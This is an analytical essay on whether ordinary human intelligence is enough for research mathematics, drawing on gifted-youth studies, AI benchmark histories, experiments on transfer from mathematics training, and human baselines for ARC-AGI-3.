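Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, draws intelligence as a long line with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. People often picture the last two at opposite ends, but he puts them almost together because their brains are nearly the same. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either man's. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

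The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws the same conclusion about AI in a line that Barnett quotes: "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." If nearly all the work is in building a machine as clever as the village idiot, AI should pass Einstein soon after reaching that level.

The anatomical argument is weaker than it looks. A mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so a list of shared parts can't show how close two minds are. Similar designs can also perform very differently. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, points out that human bodies are nearly identical in design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

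AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations could cause much of the variation in intelligence. Every generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Barnett compares people to a hundred identical machines, each with a different random part broken. Some stop, some slow down and some work as before, though their designs are almost the same. On this account, Einstein had the same parts as other people but fewer faults than most.

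If people differ in intelligence mainly because of faults in a shared design, their differences tell us little about how hard it is to improve a machine. The fact that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse doesn't mean that adding one makes it better. An AI at median human level has a different design with its own limits, so its developer can't assume that repairing faults would bring it to Einstein's level. AI Impacts therefore concludes that human variation alone is weak evidence about how fast AI will progress.

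### How wide is the human range?

The case that human ability varies widely starts from what people can do. *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, an online discussion on LessWrong and the EA Forum, opens by suggesting that in mathematics, programming, writing and many other fields, the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The opening post's guess for chess is that the gap between Magnus Carlsen and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a "dumb" one. The median person can't usefully contribute to major open problems in mathematics at all.

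One commenter found this last example circular. A problem stays open because the best people have failed to solve it, so the median person couldn't solve it either, however narrow the human range was. This is a good objection to using famous problems as evidence, but it applies less to ordinary research mathematics, which the median adult can't do but thousands of people who aren't the best in the world can.

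Absolute measurements seem to support a narrow range. Another commenter cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 collected measurements of human abilities that have a natural unit, including physical ones such as running. Wechsler often found a ratio of only two or three between the best and worst person in a thousand. But AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

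These findings are compatible if output is the product of several qualities, such as ability, hours, persistence and choice of problem. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague on each of six such qualities produces about 11 times as much (1.5⁶). Large gaps in achievement can therefore come from modest differences in ability.

Comparing humans with animals does not settle the question, because the answer depends on whether one measures differences or ratios. In a 1960s experiment that a commenter found, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The difference between the children and the best humans (622 trials) is slightly smaller than the difference between the monkeys and the children (710). But the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only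 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. Small children are also a poor stand-in for adults at the lower end of the range.

### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts also looked at how long machines took to get from beginner level to the level of the best people. Its longest example is in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957 a program played at a rating of about 800, which is typical of a beginner, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's rating before or since. (Carlsen's record is 2882.)

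*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) treats AlphaGo's defeat of the top-ranked player as the end point. The group also dated the crossing for English draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020) and for StarCraft, a fast strategy video game (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). It covered the labelling of photographs in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

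| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | about 1998 | about 2019 | about 21, to a high professional level |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

In the games, AI took decades to progress from beginner to top human level. The short time for labelling photographs is less reliable because hardly anyone competes at it. The researchers recruited the five beginners from among themselves and their friends, and the "top human" was one trained volunteer with an error rate of 5.1%.

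The time machines spent below the human range also varied by task. The first complete chess program was apparently already as good as a human beginner, but image recognition took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person. This is presumably because evolution gave nearly everyone excellent eyesight but no talent for chess, so an untrained person starts near the top of the scale in image recognition and near the bottom in chess. Research mathematics is much more like chess, so a median adult's competence at it is weak evidence of how good the underlying mind is.

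Calendar time is also a rough measure of the distance between two people's abilities, because it depends on developers' money and computing power. AI went from GPT-4's weak mathematics in 2023 to the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. AI took much longer to cross the human range in chess, but companies were spending vastly more on AI during the mathematics period.

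### Children who were good at mathematics

Better evidence about people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. According to *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006), children who scored in the top 3% on ordinary school tests could take the SAT, the US college entrance exam, at 12 or 13, four or five years early. Few had formally studied algebra, so for them the mathematics section tested reasoning more than schooling. The researchers followed them into middle age. They compared three groups by the doctorates their members had earned by 33, counting law and medical degrees.

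| When identified | Ability for their age | Any doctorate | Men with a doctorate in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 | top 1 in 100 | about 25% | 0.4% |
| 1976–79 | top 1 in 200 | more than 30% | 2.2% |
| 1980–83 | top 1 in 10,000 | more than 50% | 8.7% |

About 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, so a two-hour test at age 12 identified a group who were about 50 times as likely as others to earn one. All three ability groups were exceptional, but men in the most able group were still about 22 times as likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics as men in the least able group.

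The groups grew up at different times, which might explain some of this. The researchers therefore also compared the top quarter by mathematics score (averaging 620 out of 800) with the bottom quarter (averaging 455) within the first two groups. The top quarter were more likely to earn doctorates and patents, and to get tenure at a leading US university. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports similar results for more than 2,300 people, using mathematics and verbal scores together, with extra ability making a difference throughout the top 1%.

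These children also learned at very different speeds. At summer schools, those who had scored 500 or more on either section could get through a full high-school course in three weeks, and those who had scored 700 or more could get through at least twice as much. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that motivated people all learn at about the same rate. Barnett, who had defended a version of that idea, later said that learning rates were still highly unequal.

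The study included no median adults, so it can't show what they could do. It found that very able children become mathematicians more often than slightly less able ones, which would be true whether the median adult could do the job slowly or not at all.

### Ability, training and interest

Most of the ablest children did not go into mathematics, so ability is not the only thing keeping people out of it. Of the men in the top group, 91% earned no doctorate in mathematics, and many became engineers, doctors, lawyers or computer scientists. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015) reports that 4.1% of the first two groups had tenure at a major research university, in any subject.

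Interest explains much of this. According to *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while the balance of their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicts their field. Their interests make the prediction of field more accurate. The girls in the study earned doctorates about as often as the boys but were less likely to choose mathematics. Compared with the boys, they tended to have broader interests and verbal skills that were stronger relative to their mathematical skills.

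Lubinski and Benbow also describe a separate group of 714 graduate students at top US science and mathematics departments. Compared with the rest, those who had become leaders in their fields by age 50 had been less interested in other things and more interested in their subject, and had spent more time on it. The top 1% of the world's adults is more than 50 million people, far more than the number of research mathematicians, so the scarcity of mathematicians is weak evidence that few people could do the work.

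Training is harder to separate from ability. Barnett quotes the educator Sal Khan, who imagines asking a literate European 400 years ago how many people could ever learn to read. Khan suggests the answer might have been 20 or 30%, which would have been far too low. People may be making the same mistake about calculus today. Yet rich countries have already tried teaching mathematics to everyone for about a decade, and a quarter of adults in the OECD's survey still had trouble with problems that take several steps. Better teaching might achieve much more, but it would have to improve results a great deal to turn most of those adults into research mathematicians.

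David Bessis thinks ordinary human intelligence could extend up to research mathematics. The physicist Hans Bethe said that John von Neumann's brain made him seem to be "from another species", and Bessis argues in *Genes can't explain genius* that inequality on this scale is too extreme to be genetic. Traits that depend on many genes of small effect, such as height, usually follow a bell curve, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. In *Beyond Nature and Nurture*, Bessis takes seriously Descartes' statement that he owed his success to a method. His book *Mathematica* (2024) collects similar remarks by other great mathematicians and scientists. The central claim of *Mathematical Thinking Isn't What You Think It Is* (2024), a Quanta Magazine interview about the book, is that people can expand their mathematical abilities far beyond what they think possible.

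Bessis is probably right that genes alone don't produce a mathematician like von Neumann. Some process has to magnify the differences between people, and years of good mental habits could plausibly do that. But that process needs initial differences to magnify. For example, a child who finds mathematics slightly easier may enjoy it more, practise more and move further ahead each year. Great mathematicians also can't tell from their own experience whether their methods would work for everyone else.

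In *Twins reared apart do not exist*, Bessis warns against concluding that a talent is innate because it is striking, appears early and has no obvious social cause. This is a fair warning about the gifted children, since a 12-year-old has already had 12 years of experience. It matters less for the claim about median adults, because their childhoods are over, and a 30-year-old who learns slowly faces the same problem whether the slowness comes from genes or early experience.

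The answer depends on whether training can make people learn faster as well as raise their skill. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) describes a case where training apparently didn't speed up learning. Its author is very bad at some mixture of spatial reasoning and manual dexterity, and finds it extremely hard to improve. The post treats slow learning as the basic deficit and low skill as the result, but has no good explanation for either.

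"An astonishing regularity in student learning rate", a study of classroom data, emphasised how similar students' learning rates were. In a blog post, *Critique of Paper*, an educator replies that a student at the 75th percentile still learned about twice as fast as one at the 25th, and that mathematics majors at elite universities are well above the 99th percentile. The educator adds that the study's method can assign two students the same learning rate even if one learned far more from the initial lesson and needed far less practice.

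Settling the question would require paying a random sample of adults to study mathematics full-time for ten years or more, with excellent teachers, and nobody has done this.

### Is there a minimum?

In most work, people with less ability still produce something useful, as a slow typist still produces usable pages. Research mathematics may be different, because someone who can't keep a problem's definitions in mind while trying out an idea won't prove even part of a theorem. AI Impacts notes that in one year of the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The entrants who scored zero surely knew some mathematics, but they couldn't solve any of the problems in the time available.

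If research has a minimum like this, it can exclude most people even if the human range is narrow. One high jumper can clear a bar that another can't, even if their best jumps differ by only a centimetre. Yudkowsky's own view of the brain makes this plausible. He thinks evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with it at all. Small differences matter a great deal when people work that close to the limit of what a brain can do.

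The two milestones could then be close together even if the claim about median adults is false. A median adult might never become a mathematician, but a system at the same level might need only a small improvement from its developer to reach the level of an academic mathematician.

Nobody knows where the minimum is, if there is one. Lubinski and Benbow reject an "ability threshold", but they mean a level above which more ability stops mattering. Their results don't show whether there is a level below which research is impossible. The 0.4% in their first group is about three men out of 840. If those three were typical of their group, any minimum is no higher than roughly the top 1%, but it could be far lower. A test can also miss people. Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, which began in the 1920s, tested two future Nobel prizewinners, including Shockley, and turned both away because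 its test was mostly verbal.

It is hard to defend an absolute minimum intelligence for research mathematics anywhere near the median. Anyone who can follow rules with a pencil and paper can check a formal proof one line at a time, but they may be unable to learn the subject and find a proof before they forget, give up or die. Someone who would need 300 years to reach the edge of current research can't become a mathematician, but a machine with the same mind might.

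### Speed, copies and memory

If a machine with a median adult's cognition ran 100 times as fast as a brain, it would do a century of thinking in a year. It wouldn't need to sleep or earn a living, and developers could make as many copies as they could afford.

AI has made up for slow learning with more practice before. Barnett notes that AlphaGo took about 100 million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, who had played about 50,000. AlphaGo learned 2,000 times less from each game and still caught up. But a Go program can check whether it has won, and it can play as many games as needed. Mathematics offers similar conditions when Lean can check a proof, but not when a mathematician is deciding which definition to try.

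Copies help most when success takes luck as well as skill. If one attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000, then ten thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and fifty thousand give more than 99%. The true chance is lower because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent. For a median mind, the important question is whether p is tiny or zero, since more attempts help only if p is above zero. For a problem at the edge of modern mathematics, p might well be zero until the mind has learned a great deal.

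Suppose Euclid had a few hours to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but could hand parts of the problem to copies of himself, who could hand parts of theirs to further copies. Euclid was a much better mathematician than the median adult, but he would probably still fail. The known proof uses elliptic curves and modular forms, which rest on many layers of ideas that nobody had in 300 BC. A copy could use up its few hours just reading the definitions. It could write a summary for the next copy, but that copy would still have to understand it.

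Enough copies of Euclid could in principle find a proof by trying every possible string of symbols, but this would not use Euclid's mathematical ability, since any patient clerk could check the strings. The search would also take far too long. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 50, and a million copies each checking a million strings a second would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ years to try them all. A full formal proof of the theorem would be vastly longer than 100 symbols.

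Euclid would do much better with fewer copies and a longer memory. A single Euclid with a modern library, good teachers and 50 years could probably learn the proof, because he mainly lacks training. The same arrangement would help a median mind less. But it is the fairest version of the claim, since it removes the limits of lifespan and forgetting without changing the quality of thought.

A machine that stores its notes perfectly is like a person with a very good filing system. But if it can also hold a thousand definitions in mind at once, its working memory is above the median, and its success would show only that a mind better than the median can do research mathematics.

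AI reached research mathematics after developers trained models on more mathematical text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. The models became far better than the median adult at mathematics while they were still worse at some everyday tasks. Because developers didn't start with a system equal to a median adult and give it more time, the models' theorems don't test whether ordinary human intelligence extends to research mathematics. A direct test would need a system that matched the median adult in every respect, exceeded them in none, and then studied only mathematics.

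## Does skill in mathematics carry over to other abilities in AI systems?

Research mathematicians can nearly always do the ordinary things that other adults do, such as reading a map or planning a holiday, so it is natural to infer that a machine able to do research mathematics must be generally intelligent too. This reverses the claim about median adults, which concerns whether ordinary intelligence is enough for mathematics.

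Skill in mathematics could imply general ability for two reasons. A system may need general intelligence before it can do research mathematics, or learning mathematics may improve its other abilities. Researchers call the second possibility transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

### Mathematics as a route to AGI

In online discussions around 2013, when programs could prove only routine theorems without help, some people expected mathematicians' ingenuity to be one of the last things AI would match before reaching human level. One commenter reasoned that a system able to find short, ingenious proofs must have something like a mathematician's understanding, including a way of forming and relating concepts. The commenter could imagine one exception, a machine that reasoned well about abstract objects but couldn't apply this to the physical world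 or work out its own place in it. Others expected mathematics to come early, citing the geometer Mikhail Gromov, who thought that every brain outdoes the greatest mathematicians when it learns to recognise something like the five-fold symmetry of a starfish.

Google researcher Christian Szegedy argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that mathematical reasoning is just reasoning, because anything people can specify precisely counts as mathematics, including computer programs, chip designs and physical models. In his view, a system that was good at one branch of mathematics wouldn't count as general, but one that could learn to reason in virtually any branch would be a convincing demonstration of AGI. In a 2019 draft, he predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and said the best way to get there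 was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

His method was autoformalization, in which a system learns to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a form a computer can check. People had formalized only a tiny part of mathematics, so the system would have to translate the rest itself. As its reasoning improved, its translations would too, giving it more to learn from. He expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to posing interesting questions and directing the machine, which is close to what happened in 2026.

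Szegedy expects such a system to cope with all sciences "once they are formalized precisely", but most everyday problems never are. Nobody has written exact rules for calming an angry customer, for example, and working out what the customer wants is often most of the job. Szegedy also planned to combine his reasoning engine with perception in other systems, so he saw mathematics as supplying one component of a general machine.

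By 2026 AI companies were making a similar argument. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu explain why the company cares about mathematics. It was first useful as a benchmark, because everyone agrees on what a question means and whether an answer is right. Bubeck now sees a further benefit, which is that a model has to find and correct its own errors to prove theorems, since a proof can take weeks of thought and one mistake ruins everything that depends on it. He says "we are hoping" that this will generalise to other fields, and compares it to how people teach one another mathematics because it trains them to think logically.

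Ryu noticed everyday abilities improving at about the same time as mathematics. He recalls that in early 2025, models couldn't divide the costs of a camping trip among three friends or find a good hour for a call between Korea, Paris and California. That summer they were winning olympiad medals. But Bubeck couldn't attribute the improvement to any single change, because OpenAI had improved many things at once. The OpenAI Podcast therefore gives a reason to expect transfer but doesn't measure it.

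Bubeck also points out that OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says the same of the 2025 olympiad model, which OpenAI trained with general-purpose reinforcement learning and no formal proof tools. This is encouraging for AGI, but it doesn't show that skill in one subject carries over to another. If OpenAI uses the same method to teach a model biology, the model may become good at biology without any help from its mathematical skill.

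### How transfer could work

Transfer is possible because a language model uses many of the same parameters for every task. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced a correct solution. That may include general habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, trying a second method or noticing a contradiction, which would also help with tasks like preparing a tax return. It may also include tricks that work only in mathematics contests, such as expecting the answer to be a whole number. Because the parameters are shared, training on mathematics can also damage other abilities.

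Mathematics also differs from most work in ways that could limit transfer. Its rules are clear, a problem usually states everything needed to solve it, and a computer can often check the answer. In a negotiation, a long, careful chain of reasoning may start from a false belief about what the other side wants, and no contradiction will reveal the mistake.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

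Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised training, a copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct.

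| Average score (%) | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Four other reasoning tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints this average as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.) The other reasoning tests cover science, programming, planning and medicine. The last group covers conversation, common sense, following instructions and detecting invented facts. Supervised training on mathematics greatly lowered scores on this group, while reinforcement learning slightly raised them. Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning disrupts the model less because the model learns from text it was already likely to write. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model used logical words such as "but" and "so",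 whereas supervised training also changed its use of many words unrelated to the problem.

The averages make the benefit look broader than it was. Planning alone supplied about two-thirds of the reinforcement-trained model's gain on other reasoning, rising from 10.7% to 65.4%. Its score for following instructions rose by less than one point. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

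On the tests that need little reasoning, the reinforcement-trained model has an index of 29, but this falls to about 5 without one conversation test, on which its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low starting score. A base model has had no training as an assistant, so a very low first score may only mean that it didn't answer in the required format, which training on almost any set of questions could fix.

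Later work supports the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics keeps a model's other skills in better balance than supervised training does, though the gains outside mathematics are limited. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models trained to find counterexamples improved on other mathematics tests only at the reinforcement learning stage. But the difference may depend on whose solutions the model learns from. In *ROSS* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model trained on selected parts of its own mathematics solutions improved on every programming and instruction-following test in the study. Supervised training on its full successful solutions improved those scores even more.

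In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how well training in mathematics and in other subjects transfers. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one subject, then tested each copy on all four subjects. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
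|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on mathematics improved every other skill tested, but far less than training on that skill directly. Logic training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, even though the logic problems were all riddles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, which can't have taught the model much mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything made this knowledge usable. If so, some apparent transfer is the model getting better at using knowledge it already had.

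Another problem with the science result is that the scores were below chance. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, the copy trained only on mathematics rose from 10.7% to 19.6%. Such low scores suggest missing or unreadable answers, so this copy may have improved mainly by learning to finish its answers properly. The order of training also mattered. A copy trained on science and then on mathematics fell from 38.3% to 25.4% in science, while one trained on mathematics and then on science reached 40.8%.

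Other experiments disagree about how far mathematics transfers:

- In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the best source of transfer for the model Qwen3.5-4B. It helped with programming, database queries and general knowledge, where the gain was at least 25.9 points with 95% confidence. Other subjects did little for mathematics or harmed it, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found.
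- The developers of *Falcon-H1R* (2026) found that training only on mathematics gave a science score of 61.3%, slightly higher than the 60.9% from training only on science.
- In *WildSci* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics didn't get better at science. It scored 28.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.4% when the researchers added science questions to its training.
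- *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which mathematics training improved logic puzzles by 13.35% but made programming 3.23% worse.

These models differ in size and prior training, so there is probably no single rate of transfer. They are also small. Companies train their largest models on many subjects at once, and nobody has published an experiment that trains the models behind the 2026 proofs on mathematics alone.

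Nearly all of these tests have definite answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also covers open-ended tasks, and compares training with an automatic check to training with a reward model, a second model that scores each response. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics didn't carry over as well to chat requests. On open-ended tasks, training with an automatic check soon stopped helping, whatever the model practised on. This is the best evidence against Bubeck's hope, because it suggests that companies have to reward good advice if they want a model to give it.

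Training on mathematics also leaves less room for other subjects. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), researchers removed the mathematics from a collection of 10 trillion word fragments and replaced it with other text. For the same amount of training, models trained with the mathematics improved less in comprehensive reasoning than models trained without it.

Skill may carry over unevenly even within mathematics. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt suggests that models are especially useful in optimisation because OpenAI employs experts in that field, who have produced a lot of training data and guided the models.

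### When scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on different mental tests rise together because they all depend on one underlying ability, *g*, for general intelligence. One common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether AI models have a similar factor.

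Krakauer's data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but over half of the possible scores are missing. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with results on all five of its core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. It has four steps:

1. Put the models in rows and the benchmarks in columns, and rescale each column to have the same average and spread.
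2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Find the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model. Krakauer calls it *G*.
4. Calculate what share of all the variation *G* accounts for.

If each pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

For five benchmarks, it is 20% if they are unrelated and 100% if they are perfectly correlated.

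*G* accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores, far more than it does in people. Much of this is because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. To correct for this, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation was then 0.71, and *g*'s share was 77% both by the formula and in Krakauer's full calculation.

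The "fall" in the title comes from comparing two periods. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, *G* accounted for 92% of the variation, but among seven from April to September 2024 it accounted for only 77%. Krakauer attributes this to companies specialising in areas such as programming and long reasoning, after a period when they had all relied on larger models and more text. That is plausible, but the samples are tiny. The first period was also twice as long as the second, so general progress over time may have inflated the 92% figure. For the period after September 2024, Krakauer had only four models with enough scores, too few for a statistical test.

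Krakauer also subtracted *G* from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as trade-offs between abilities. But the subtraction itself almost guarantees negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in *G*, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative remainders on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −1/4, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. The remaining positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, but the two kinds of mathematics did not correlate positively with each other.

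Even a perfect correlation between models' scores in different subjects wouldn't show that skill in one carries over to another. A company with more money can give its next model more compute, more text and better training in every subject, and all the scores will rise even if no skill helps another. To find out whether mathematics helps with programming, researchers need to change the mathematics training and nothing else, as Huan and colleagues did. Krakauer's benchmarks also leave out sight, hearing and long-term memory, on which models have been much weaker than people.

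### Solving problems and originating concepts

None of these tests measures whether a mind originates an idea or copies it from elsewhere, a distinction Tsvi Benson-Tilsen draws in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen calls originating an idea having it "originarily", even if others have had the idea before. Children, for example, mostly work out the concept of a chair for themselves and attach the word to it afterwards, whereas language models take their concepts from text. Benson-Tilsen regards the ability to originate ideas as the mark of general intelligence. A machine could lack this ability and still solve many hard problems within an existing framework.

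Benson-Tilsen also thinks that when AI does something impressive, people conclude that the machine is more intelligent than they thought, but should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls this second conclusion the "missing update". For example, people once took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence and now don't.

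Abram Demski, debating Benson-Tilsen, replied that models are already slightly creative. He expected that a model that kept getting better at proving theorems would eventually have to invent new abstractions as it worked. At the time, he found that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic error, such as assuming what they were supposed to prove.

AI has since overcome that weakness, as its Lean-checked proofs show. It is less clear whether AI originates concepts. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to make large gains on problems that can be solved by something like extended algebra, and doesn't see such gains as a sign of AGI. Benson-Tilsen would be more surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building theories on them. The closest examples so far are the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof and OpenAI's new sieve. Both look like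 the inventions Demski predicted, though Claude had human help with the first. Mathematicians have had only weeks to adopt either idea, so it is too early to say whether AI has passed Benson-Tilsen's test.

A weakness of the missing update is that people can apply it after every success, so no achievement ever counts as evidence of general intelligence. Demski complains of "god-of-the-gaps arguing", in which critics treat whatever AI hasn't done yet as fundamental. Benson-Tilsen partly avoids this problem by saying in advance what would be surprising, but adds that even useful new concepts might turn out not to need much general intelligence.

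### What a theorem is evidence of

The models of late 2026 prove major theorems but still fail at some tasks that ordinary adults find easy, so research mathematics doesn't require general intelligence if that means matching the median adult at everything. An earlier forum post, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, described a more extreme hypothetical system that could do work that would take a person a thousand years but still get 9.9 − 9.11 wrong.

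The claim is more convincing when applied to a mathematician's whole job. A machine that chose its own questions, built theories and supervised students would need to remember what it had tried and judge what other people knew and cared about. Success at all of this would be much better evidence of general intelligence than a proof, but it would still leave some abilities untested, such as sight. Lev Pontryagin, one of the leading topologists of the twentieth century, was blind from the age of 14.

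Reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves reasoning on other problems with definite answers, but training on those problems directly usually helps much more. A developer who wants to bring a weak ability up to the median adult's level should therefore train that ability rather than rely on more training in mathematics.

Skill in mathematics could also lead to AGI indirectly, by helping people invent better AI. Demski argues that models don't need to be very creative for this, because they can take over the laborious parts of research and leave people more time to think. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would speed up the search for AGI but doubts that it would even double the pace. Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing ideas are the kind that most researchers never have, however much spare time they get.

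## Where does AI still fall short of an ordinary adult?

Many AI benchmarks have no human baseline, and some that have one tested very few people. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning in games, describes the human baselines for several benchmarks. The baseline for AI GameStore came from 106 people recruited online. BabyVision, a set of 388 visual questions, was tested on 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. GameWorld, a set of 170 game tasks, was tested on two graduate students in computer science, whose results can show that a task is humanly possible but not what the median adult would score.

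### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has a much larger human study. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, launched the benchmark in March 2026. It has 135 puzzle games on a 64×64 grid of coloured squares, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a square or undoes a move, then sees what has changed. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

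ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that they varied in age, education, income and occupation. ARC Prize paid them for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and let them try each game only once. These participants are much closer to the general public than graduate students are, but they aren't a random sample of the world's adults, because they were all in one rich city and had 90 minutes to spare.

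The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because ARC Prize defines intelligence as learning efficiently. Suppose the human baseline for a level is h actions and an AI takes a actions. If the AI takes more than h, its score for the level is

(h/a)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the marks. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another AI system that plays the games, explains that later levels count for more. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

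At first, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median player's number, because one lucky early choice could set a target that nobody else could reach by skill. It also raised the maximum for a single level from 100% to 115%, so that a strong player could make up for one poor level. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but a perfect score now means playing like a typical person in a group of about ten, rather than like one of the best.

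h is the median among people who completed the level, so it sets a higher bar than the median participant would. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. Its table for the 25 public games adds up to only 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

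In March the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Since most people who tried the public games didn't finish them, Astra is probably well ahead of the median adult at this kind of task.

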